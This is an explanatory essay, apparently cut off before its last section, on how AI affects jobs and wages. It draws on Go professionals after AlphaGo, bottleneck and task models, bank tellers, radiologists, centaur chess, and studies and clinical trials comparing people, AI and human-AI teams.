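Lee Sedol retired in 2019. The following year he said on Korean television that AlphaGo had influenced the decision (Kim, *Lee Sedol*). In August 2026 he told 연, with a laugh, that he was in a way the first person to lose a job in the age of AI (*나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*, 2026).

Lee was saying that the job had lost its meaning for him, not that a program had taken his place in tournaments. He had hoped to advance the game and inspire others by showing them new directions, but he could no longer do that once professionals had to follow AI and try to understand it. He had learned Go as an art without correct answers, and now studying it meant looking up the AI's answers.

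This is a real loss, and measures of move quality do not capture it. A professional's job includes playing matches, finding new ideas, reviewing games with colleagues and teaching. People still play the matches, but AI has taken over much of the search for new ideas and much of the reviewing. Shin Jin-seo, quoted by Choi and colleagues, said that the old practice of replaying a game and discussing its mistakes with other players had become "almost meaningless", because a program shows at once which move lost the game. He also said that AI had helped his own play without limit, though another champion who faced the same technology lost his reason to play.

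Age may partly explain this. Lee was 36 when he retired, and Shin Jin-seo was 19. Much of what Lee had learned about good openings over two decades had become obsolete, and in Choi and colleagues' data, players of his generation were falling behind younger ones. Older professionals had knowledge that was once scarce but had become easy to get.

Lee has found other work, lecturing at universities, designing board games and appearing on television. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee, 2026), a Korea Herald article by a reporter who shares his surname, describes his latest project, a five-part series called "Unemployed Lee Se-dol" in which he tries jobs that AI cannot yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks. Most people who lose a career are not famous enough to make a television programme about it.

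### Do Go players earn more than before?

Because every game still has one winner and one loser, professionals can all play better without earning more. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. Choi and colleagues put the rise at 2.4 percentage points after controlling for other differences between the players. If total prize money stayed the same, AI moved income from older to younger professionals, even though both groups were playing better than before.

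To know whether the total changed, we would need prize money, match fees and the number of paid professionals before and after 2017. The figures we have are much less complete. Choi and colleagues report that in 2020 Shin Jin-seo won about $921,000 in prizes and Japan's Iyama Yuta about $1.18 million, and that China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each hold more than ten major professional tournaments a year. So superhuman AI had not destroyed the top of the profession four years after AlphaGo's win. But we have no earlier figures to compare these with, and we can learn little from them about ordinary professionals.

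Many ordinary professionals depend on teaching, as the Go writer John Fairbairn points out in *Scenarios for the future of pro go*. AI could plausibly do more damage here, because a pupil, unlike a spectator, may not care whether the teacher is human. Morse said that a strong amateur who wanted reliable answers once had to travel to Asia to find enough good players to ask, but can now test an idea on KataGo at home. For such pupils, AI replaces some of what a professional used to provide.

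Beginners get less from AI. The amateur champion Hu Yuqing told Xinmin Weekly that it was indispensable for amateurs of about 6 dan and above (dan are the ranks of advanced players), but of little use to those of 4 dan or below. Go programs give winning chances, point margins and recommended moves but no explanation, and weaker players learn little by memorising moves they do not understand. Morse sees them become too sure that a move is right because KataGo agrees with it. The preschool teacher in Wuzhen who feared for the game after Lee's defeat was teaching the pupils whom Go programs help least. This gives such teachers some protection against being replaced by AI, but it might not last, since a language model that could reliably put KataGo's judgments into words would remove much of it.

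Figures on pupils are also hard to interpret, because interest in Go changes for reasons unrelated to AI. South Korea had more than 1,000 children's Go classes in the early 1990s and 300 by 2014, according to 김 (2014), *아동바둑교실 침체원인과 활성화 방안 연구*. That decline came before AlphaGo, so a further fall after 2016 would not by itself show that AI caused it. In 2023, by contrast, a Netflix drama whose heroine plays Go attracted so many new enthusiasts that the Korea Baduk Association sent professionals to give lectures, according to Asia Economy's *Song Hye-kyo Interested After Watching Big Go Game*.

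### Which other jobs have the same protection?

Go professionals have kept their main task, playing Go, even though a free program does it better. Tournaments forbid computer help, and what has happened in Go so far supports Dileep George's argument that contests between people can survive when machines play better.

The protection works only where someone can check that a person is doing the work. Officials can watch players in a tournament hall, but Morse called cheating with AI "really prevalent" in online games. Writers and illustrators who want to charge more for work made without AI have a similar problem, because a customer who sees only the finished work may not be able to tell whether AI was used.

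Athletes, stage actors and live musicians have much the same protection as Go professionals. Their audience pays to see a person do something difficult and can usually tell that a person is doing it. But these occupations employ a small part of the workforce, and in many of them a few stars earn most of the money. They show that some human work can survive superhuman machines, but there may not be enough of it for everyone.

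Choi and colleagues mention another group of tasks that people may keep, including sentencing criminals, making ethical decisions about organ transplants, counselling and handling classified information. These tasks are protected because society wants to hold someone responsible, or because of concerns about trust and security. A judge who had learned from AI could still be the one who must pass sentence. Such concerns protect more workers than spectator demand does, but the protection is less secure, since governments can change the law and clients can come to trust machines.

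Most work has neither kind of protection. Choi and colleagues suggest that doctors could learn from AI's analysis of scans as Go players learn from KataGo, and doctors might well get better at reading scans that way. But no rule like those in Go stops a hospital from using the program directly on a patient's scan, and a patient with a suspicious shadow on the lung wants the right diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or a program. If the program were reliably better than a doctor who had studied with it, the hospital would have less reason to pay that doctor to read scans, though it might still need the doctor for other tasks.

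Go may in one respect understate how much AI could help workers elsewhere, because each win requires another player's loss, so players can't all win more often by improving together. In a field like surgery, more patients recover when everyone improves. A person in such work who learns from AI can become more valuable as well as more skilled, provided that AI can't yet do the whole job alone.

Go players are also unusually well placed to learn from AI. A program can score any move within seconds, and the score is nearly always right. Teachers and managers may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and may never know what would have happened otherwise. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues caution that jobs in healthcare, finance and services call for broader and less structured skills, such as dealing with customers and regulations. Go players also have a strong reason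 to learn what AI teaches, because they must play without it, whereas an office worker who can consult AI all day has less need to.

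## Why might automating some tasks raise the demand for workers?

Most workers don't have paying spectators or rules that keep machines out, so AI would have to make their work more valuable in some other way. Economists suggest that the tasks left to people may become more valuable, that customers may buy more when prices fall, and that new kinds of work may appear. All three have happened before, but each depends on conditions that AI may not meet.

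### Bottlenecks

Agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and only 2% in 2000. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, asked why a century of tractors, assembly lines and spreadsheets had not put most people out of work. Part of his answer was that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it". Most work needs several inputs at once, and improving one does not remove the need for the others.

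Autor illustrated this with the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Its name comes from the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is a number between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a step goes right. With five tasks at 0.9, output is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A worker who raises the quality of one task from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.059 to output. If machines do the other four tasks perfectly, the same improvement adds 0.09, about 50% more, so an employer has more reason to pay for a careful worker.

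Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the rest. Suppose someone has 40 hours a week for five tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by 10, up to 1. Eight hours on each gives a quality of 0.8, and multiplying the five qualities gives an output of 0.33. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend ten hours on each of the other four and do them perfectly, which raises output to 0.8. Even a machine with a quality of only 0.5 would raise output to 0.5.

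Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise under this kind of partial automation. They conclude that the usual exposure measures, which add up the risk task by task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. But an employer satisfied with the present quality could give one person the work of two instead of letting the worker spend the saved hours improving it.

The best evidence that such bottlenecks exist comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect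 of adopting all three.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, approve it and prepare it for release. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. In the standard production function with equal weights for people and machines, an elasticity of 0.25 means that quadrupling machine input alone raises output by 25%, and an unlimited amount raises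 it by 26%.

The elasticity matters for jobs as well as output. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* simulates a 1% fall in the price of AI in a typical Latin American economy. Formal employment, which comes with legal protections, grows when AI complements formal workers. When AI substitutes for them, firms demand fewer formal workers, and some of those who lose out take informal work.

Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimate may not apply to other industries, and they could not observe most of the software that companies write for their own use. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, since a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. The study measured what developers produced, so it does not show that employers hired more of them or paid them more.

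The scarce input may be users' attention rather than human work. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps grew in three of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users take time to find new ones. If users' attention limits the market, faster coding will do little to make programmers more valuable.

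Even when workers are the bottleneck, their pay may not rise. Autor points out that pay depends on how many other people can do the remaining tasks. When American house prices rose, for example, so many people became estate agents that the average agent earned no more than before. Workers also need to be able to do the tasks that machines don't. A builder who is good with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will probably earn less as excavators spread.

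It is also unclear how long bottlenecks last. In the model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), automating a step brings a larger gain if AI can also do the steps next to it, because a person does not have to take over in between. Much of the gain therefore comes only once AI can handle long chains of steps. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve steadily. The fact that people remain necessary for a few years is thus weak evidence that they will stay necessary.

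*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) raises a more basic objection. In its model, machines become more productive at a task as data about it accumulate. If this can continue without limit, machines eventually do everything, even when tasks are gross complements. Capital flows towards the tasks with scarce data, because those tasks hold back the rest. So the bottleneck that makes a worker valuable also makes replacing that worker more profitable. This result holds only if machines can improve without limit at every task, including those that leave few records to learn from, such as calming an angry customer in person.

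### Will customers buy more?

Whether a firm needs fewer people also depends on how much more it can sell. Steele and Cruz give the example of a firm whose analysts use software to write ten reports. The software then becomes twice as efficient. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the same analysts can now produce 13.3 reports, so the firm has work for all of them only if clients want a third more. If the elasticity is 5, they can produce 14.8, and clients would have to want 48% more.

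Clients may well want more if the price falls. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose automation halves both the labour needed for each unit and the price. If ε is constant, sales are 2^ε times as high, and each sale needs half as much labour, so

new employment = old employment × 2^ε / 2

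Employment falls to 71% of its old level when ε = 0.5, stays the same when ε = 1, and doubles when ε = 2.

This example is favourable to workers because it assumes that the price falls as much as the labour needed per unit. If wages are half of a firm's costs and the machine is free, halving the labour per unit cuts unit costs by only 25%. Even if the firm passes on the whole saving, employment holds up only if ε is at least 2.4. A firm with few competitors may keep part of the saving as profit, in which case ε must be even higher.

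Demand has sometimes grown enough to outweigh the labour saved by automation. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the 19th century, but the number of factory weavers grew. Since each yard needed only a fiftieth of the labour, output must have grown more than fifty-fold. Factory weavers' wages also rose sharply relative to other workers' late in the century, after decades of stagnant factory wages. But these figures leave out the artisans who had woven by hand. According to research cited by Steele and Cruz, less skilled power loom workers replaced them at half the pay.

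Farming, by contrast, became far more productive but lost most of its jobs, as people spent a smaller share of their income on food. They spent the money on other things, and producing those things employed other people. Autor estimates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Most people preferred to work longer and buy more. This is a good reason to expect that people will keep finding things to spend money on, but those things may not need much human labour.

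### What happened to bank tellers?

American bank tellers are the best-known example of how demand can save jobs. Banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, and the number of machines rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Yet according to Autor, the number of tellers grew from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

Bessen found that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in a typical urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more urban branches to compete for customers. Tellers also became more valuable to the bank, because they spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and other services.

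With 43% more branches and 35% fewer tellers in each, the number of tellers in urban branches would have fallen by about 7%, so the new branches offset most, but not all, of the loss. Autor adds that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so cash machines do not account for all of the new branches. Because the labour force was growing, tellers also made up a smaller share of American workers in 2010 than in 1980.

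Many teller jobs have disappeared since then. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, reports that the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, which counts tellers differently, reports 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% decline by 2035.

Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, but Oks argues that smartphones made many branches unnecessary, because customers who can deposit a cheque by phone have little reason to visit one. The number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009. Oks relies mostly on timing, which would be weak evidence on its own, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributes the decline to online banking.

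This is another example of Frey and Osborne's point about lamplighters, that a technology can end a job without doing the job's tasks. It is a serious problem for the bottleneck argument, which assumes that the way a product is made won't change. A teller who sold loans across the counter was valuable to a branch, but once customers stopped coming, it no longer mattered that a cash machine couldn't sell loans.

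### Where does new work come from?

Many former farm workers and their children moved into factories and offices, often to do work that had not existed before. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) makes such new work central to its model of how technology affects labour.

They line up the tasks that go into a product on a scale from N − 1 to N, with the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage at the top. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, labour's share of income equals N − I. Total pay is then

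total pay = value added × labour share

Suppose labour's share is 60%, and machines take over another 1% of the tasks, so that I rises by 0.01. This has two effects:

- The displacement effect: labour's share falls from 60% to 59%, which on its own would cut total pay by 1.7%.
- The productivity effect: production becomes cheaper, so value added rises by about 0.01 × ln(r), where r is the cost of having people do the newly automated tasks divided by the cost of using machines.

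If the machine is 20% cheaper than people (r = 1.25), value added rises by 0.2% and total pay falls by 1.4%. If the machine costs a tenth as much as people, value added rises by 2.3% and total pay rises by 0.6%. Total pay doesn't change when people cost about 5.3 times as much as the machine.

Mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn in particular about machines that are only slightly better than workers who were already cheap. This gives some support to optimists about AI, since a program that drafts a contract for a few cents could bring a large productivity effect. But as automation proceeds, machines must save more money to keep total pay from falling. If labour's share had already fallen to 30%, people would have to cost 28 times as much as the machine for total pay to hold up.

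New tasks have the opposite effect. If N rises by 0.01, people get a new task at the top of the scale, an old one at the bottom drops out, and labour's share returns to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect and argue that it is why wages grew quickly in the past while labour's share stayed stable. Computers, for example, took over some office tasks but also created work in software development, database design and computer security.

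There is good evidence that much present work is new in this sense. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) collected the new job titles that appeared over eight decades and linked them to American census records. About 60% of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to a chart based on the study, Apollo's *60% of today’s workers are employed in occupations that didn’t exist* (2024). Moshe Vardi's figure of 0.5% was much lower because it covered only ten years and counted only new industries.

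The 60% figure does not mean that automation created those jobs, or that the people who lost the old ones got them. The change was also slow. If it was steady from 1940 to 2018, the share of workers in the old occupations shrank by a little over 1% a year. New work might appear faster if AI displaced people faster, but the figure doesn't show that it would.

The kind of new work has changed too. An earlier draft of *New Frontiers* (Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2021) found that in the four decades after the Second World War, new work was mostly in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since 1980 it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A laid-off clerk may be unable to enter those professions and may not want low-paid service work.

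Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement was stronger and reinstatement considerably weaker in the three decades before their study than in earlier decades. Total American pay almost stopped growing in the last two of those three decades. They inferred both effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries, after removing the part that changes in the prices of labour and capital could explain. Other causes, such as firms gaining more power to hold down wages, could produce the same pattern. But the estimates agree with separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries, which makes them more credible.

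Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in the new tasks included in their model, though they acknowledge that machines are better suited to some new tasks, such as automated detection. Engineers had to redesign earlier machines for a new job, which gave people time to do it first. A general-purpose language model may be able to do a new office task as soon as somebody thinks of it. New tasks would then still raise output but might not bring work back to people.

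### Does cheap prediction make judgement more valuable?

Even if AI can do many tasks, people may still be needed to decide what is worth doing. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that AI raises the value of human judgement by lowering the cost of prediction, which they define broadly as filling in missing information. By judgement they mean knowing how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

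A medical example shows how this could work. Suppose a tumour will spread in one patient in ten. Among patients whose tumours will spread, half put survival first and would gain 10 units of well-being from treatment. The other half care more about avoiding side effects and would lose 10 units. If the tumour would not spread, treatment would lower any patient's well-being by 4 units.

In this example, better prediction makes the doctor's judgement valuable. If nobody can tell which tumours will spread, no patient should have the treatment, because even one who puts survival first would lose 2.6 units on average (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4). The doctor therefore gains nothing by asking what patients value. Now suppose a program can identify the tumours that will spread. Treating every patient who has one would do as much harm as good. A doctor who asked each of these patients what they wanted could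 treat only the half who would benefit, and each of them would gain 10 units.

Better prediction can also make judgement less valuable. When a diagnosis is uncertain, a doctor has to weigh the harm of a needless operation against that of a missed cancer. If a program always gave the right diagnosis, the doctor would no longer have to weigh those risks. So even in theory, better prediction raises the value of only some kinds of judgement.

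A greater difficulty is that AI may learn to make judgements. In 2015 Autor thought the challenges of using machines for tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense "remain immense". Bessen wrote in the same year that computers did not yet have the bedside manner to guide patients through hard choices, and that computer scientists did not expect this to change soon. Language models can now hold such a conversation. They can ask a patient about side effects and survival and predict which treatment the patient would be happiest with later, so judgement becomes another prediction task.

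Programming has already moved some way in this direction. The most independent agents studied by Demirer and colleagues produce whole pull requests, so they make many small decisions that programmers used to make. People still review the result before it becomes part of the product. Whether they continue to do so will depend on how often they catch something the AI missed. Demirer and colleagues expect review to become less of a constraint if AI writes code that needs less of it.

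Some judgement would remain human even if AI could predict it perfectly, because it matters whose decision it is. Patients may insist on choosing their own treatment, and a company's owners may insist on setting its goals. But patients are not paid for deciding, and a company needs few people to set its goals, so keeping these decisions human does more to protect people's authority than their wages. For judgement to support many jobs, customers must want paid experts to make or approve decisions, or the law must require it.

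Some evidence suggests that workers gain when AI takes the simpler parts of their jobs and leaves them the harder ones. Steele and Cruz cite a study of job postings in 39 countries, which found that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, wages were slightly higher in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks. The argument about judgement predicts this result, although a small rise over so short a period could have other causes.

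### What happened to radiologists?

Radiology has become the favourite test case in this debate. When Geoffrey Hinton advised people in 2016 to stop training radiologists, he said there were already plenty and compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. Ten years later, there is a shortage. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) reports that the American College of Radiology calls it a crisis and that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Radiologists' high pay and the official forecast that the profession will grow are consistent with a shortage.

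Hinton was closer to the truth about the technology. The College now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that American regulators have cleared. Some look for possible tumours or flag urgent scans, and others measure organs or help draft reports. Hospitals have automated parts of radiologists' work but still employ radiologists.

Bottlenecks probably explain part of this. Besides reading scans, a radiologist checks the findings against the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, discusses it with other doctors and signs the report. If the hospital cannot use a report until a radiologist has signed it, faster reading does not remove the need for a radiologist. It may make the hours radiologists spend on their other tasks more valuable.

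But an ageing population would have needed more scans even without AI. Radiologists also take many years to train, so high pay cannot attract competitors as quickly as it did with estate agents. If some medical students took Hinton's advice, they made the shortage slightly worse.

The shortage therefore doesn't show that AI has increased the demand for radiologists. AI could even be doing some of their work, since the backlogs might be longer without it. A better test would be whether hospitals that adopted these tools hired more radiologists, or raised their pay more, than similar hospitals that did not.

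Demand for radiologists could also change quickly if regulators and insurers let programs report normal scans without a radiologist's signature. Hospitals would then need radiologists mainly for abnormal and doubtful cases. Doctors have more reason to resist this change if having a radiologist check the program's reading makes the diagnosis more accurate, which experiments can measure.

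## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

Employers have a strong reason to keep a person working with a capable machine if the two together do better work than the machine alone. Chess is a major source of the belief that they do. In "freestyle" or "centaur" chess, players may use computers during the game, and in its early years teams of people and computers beat the best computers.

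### The lesson of centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, who was world champion when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, promoted a kind of chess in which each player used a computer. Viswanathan Anand won three of these events in a row, from 1999 to 2001. The web page *The Rise and Fall* concludes that the format proved teams could play at a level that neither people nor computers could reach alone. But the games can't show that, because both sides were teams of a person and a computer. The pair games with AlphaGo in Wuzhen had the same flaw.

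A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess was a better test, because people and computers could enter in any combination. In a passage reproduced in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov recalled that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the surprise winners were two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398. Grandmasters are usually rated about 2500 or more. Cramton and Stephen used three computers and defeated teams of strong grandmasters.

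Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of using it could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who used a machine less well. People often cite this as "Kasparov's law" when they argue for human–AI teams at work. One tournament is weak evidence for this, especially as the winners had three computers. Amateurs with those ratings almost certainly didn't understand chess better than their programs did. Their skill was in deciding which positions the computers should examine more deeply, and programmers can build much of that skill into the software.

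Engines were also much weaker then. Kasparov writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he drew matches against two leading programs in 2003. The best people and the best programs were about equally strong, so each could notice things the other missed. Today no grandmaster can compete with a top engine on even terms. The closest current test is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. The great majority of games between leading players now end in draws. This suggests that the players seldom add enough to win, though it doesn't prove that they add nothing, since both sides have engines.

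### Augmentation and synergy

In experiments on human–AI teams, augmentation means that people do better with AI than without it. Synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. AI can easily bring augmentation without synergy. For example, a doctor might get 60% of diagnoses right alone and 75% with help from a program that gets 90% right by itself. The program helps the doctor, but patients would be better off with the program alone.

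Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. They found the following averages:

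| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

AI improved people's performance by a large amount (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. But on average, teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 comparisons involved such tasks.

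Whether a team gained depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. One of the studies in the review gave people the same kind of help with different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

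This fits the history of chess, where teams of humans and programs did well while strong players could still match the programs. It is bad news for workers in any field where AI becomes better than they are, because their help then becomes less useful too.

These averages may slightly understate how well teams do, because the researchers compared each team with the better of two scores, and the higher of two noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. More importantly, in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The review therefore shows that one common way of combining people and AI works badly, but it includes almost no tests of other ways.

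### Has generative AI changed the result?

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

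The finding on synergy rests on much less evidence than the finding on augmentation, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how well the AI did alone. Most research on generative AI at work therefore can't show whether the person was improving the AI's answer or making it worse. Removing eight outlying experiments shrank the loss to −0.20.

AI agents also did most of the review, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and call this a sanity check. In a separate check of the numbers from 30 papers, an agent built on another company's model found no incorrect averages or sample sizes. The more serious problem is that the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually test models that are out of date by publication. Newer models are stronger, so they will more often be better than the people they work with, and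 in those cases teams have tended to do worse than AI alone.

The one encouraging result for teams was that they did better, on both augmentation and synergy, when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Doctors with and without AI

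Medicine offers some of the clearest tests, because researchers have randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI and then tested the AI alone on the same cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use a language model. Access to the model made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, although the model alone did much better than they did.

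Later trials found gains. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, on complex kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group listed up to three possible diagnoses, saw suggestions from OpenAI's model GPT-5, and could then revise their lists. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis. The table also includes Everett and colleagues' trial of two ways for doctors and AI to work together, as summarised by Bentegeac and colleagues.

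| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the kidney trial, AI raised doctors' accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but they still scored about 20 points below the AI alone. Doctors in the AI group scored only 25.4% before they saw its suggestions, well below the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Comparing the two groups is therefore a better way to measure the benefit than using the AI group's rise from 25.4% to 57.5%.

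A wider review of clinical medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. AI alone does not always beat clinicians, though. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat clinicians in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Some of those models were probably much weaker than current ones. But most trials give the AI a tidy written case, whereas in a hospital somebody first has to examine the patient and decide what to write down.

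Microsoft designed its system MAI-DxO to do more of that work. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask about the patient, which examinations matter and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as results come in. It does this by simulating a panel of medical experts working on the case together.

Microsoft published results for its AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

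All the reported comparisons are between MAI-DxO and individual physicians working without it. They are strong evidence that AI alone can beat a generalist alone at this kind of simulated diagnosis, but they don't show how well a physician would do with MAI-DxO's help. They also don't show that MAI-DxO would beat the doctors who normally see the hardest cases. Hospitals usually refer these to specialists or teams, as 박 (2026) points out in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points.

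Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at a Boston hospital, again comparing its assessments with those physicians make independently. Adding a third group, in which physicians use MAI-DxO, would show whether they do better than MAI-DxO alone.

### Why can a person make a good answer worse?

A person who reviews an AI's answers can overrule the AI when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. In the kidney trial, the first mistake was much more common. In 178 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but doctors adopted the right diagnosis in only 85 of them. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion.

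Radiologists made the opposite mistake, trusting AI too much, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The high error rate after a perfect start makes this an unusually harsh test, but it shows how easily wrong suggestions can mislead trained people.

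Some simple arithmetic shows why reviewing becomes harder to justify as AI improves. Suppose that a person sees each of the AI's answers and decides whether to change it. Then

team accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

- a is the AI's accuracy when it works alone.
- s is the share of the AI's right answers that the person spoils.
- c is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person corrects.

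Suppose a human reviewer spoils 5% of an AI's right answers and corrects 45% of its wrong ones. If the AI alone is right 73% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to about 82%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy stays the same. If it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer lowers accuracy to 94.5%, because there are 99 times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct.

People may overrule a program less often once they learn how good it is. That would help, but they might also stop looking for its mistakes, as the radiologists seem to have done. Someone reviewing a very accurate program is useful only if they accept almost all of its answers and still notice the rare wrong one.

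Training may help people do this. Bentegeac and colleagues mention a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors first took a course on using AI. Doctors with AI then scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without it. The evidence on explanations is less consistent. They made no clear difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 review people gained more from AI that explained its answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians given a misleading answer often stuck with their first diagnosis or switched to a worse one. Showing them the model's reasoning did not solve the problem.

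### AI assistance in real workplaces

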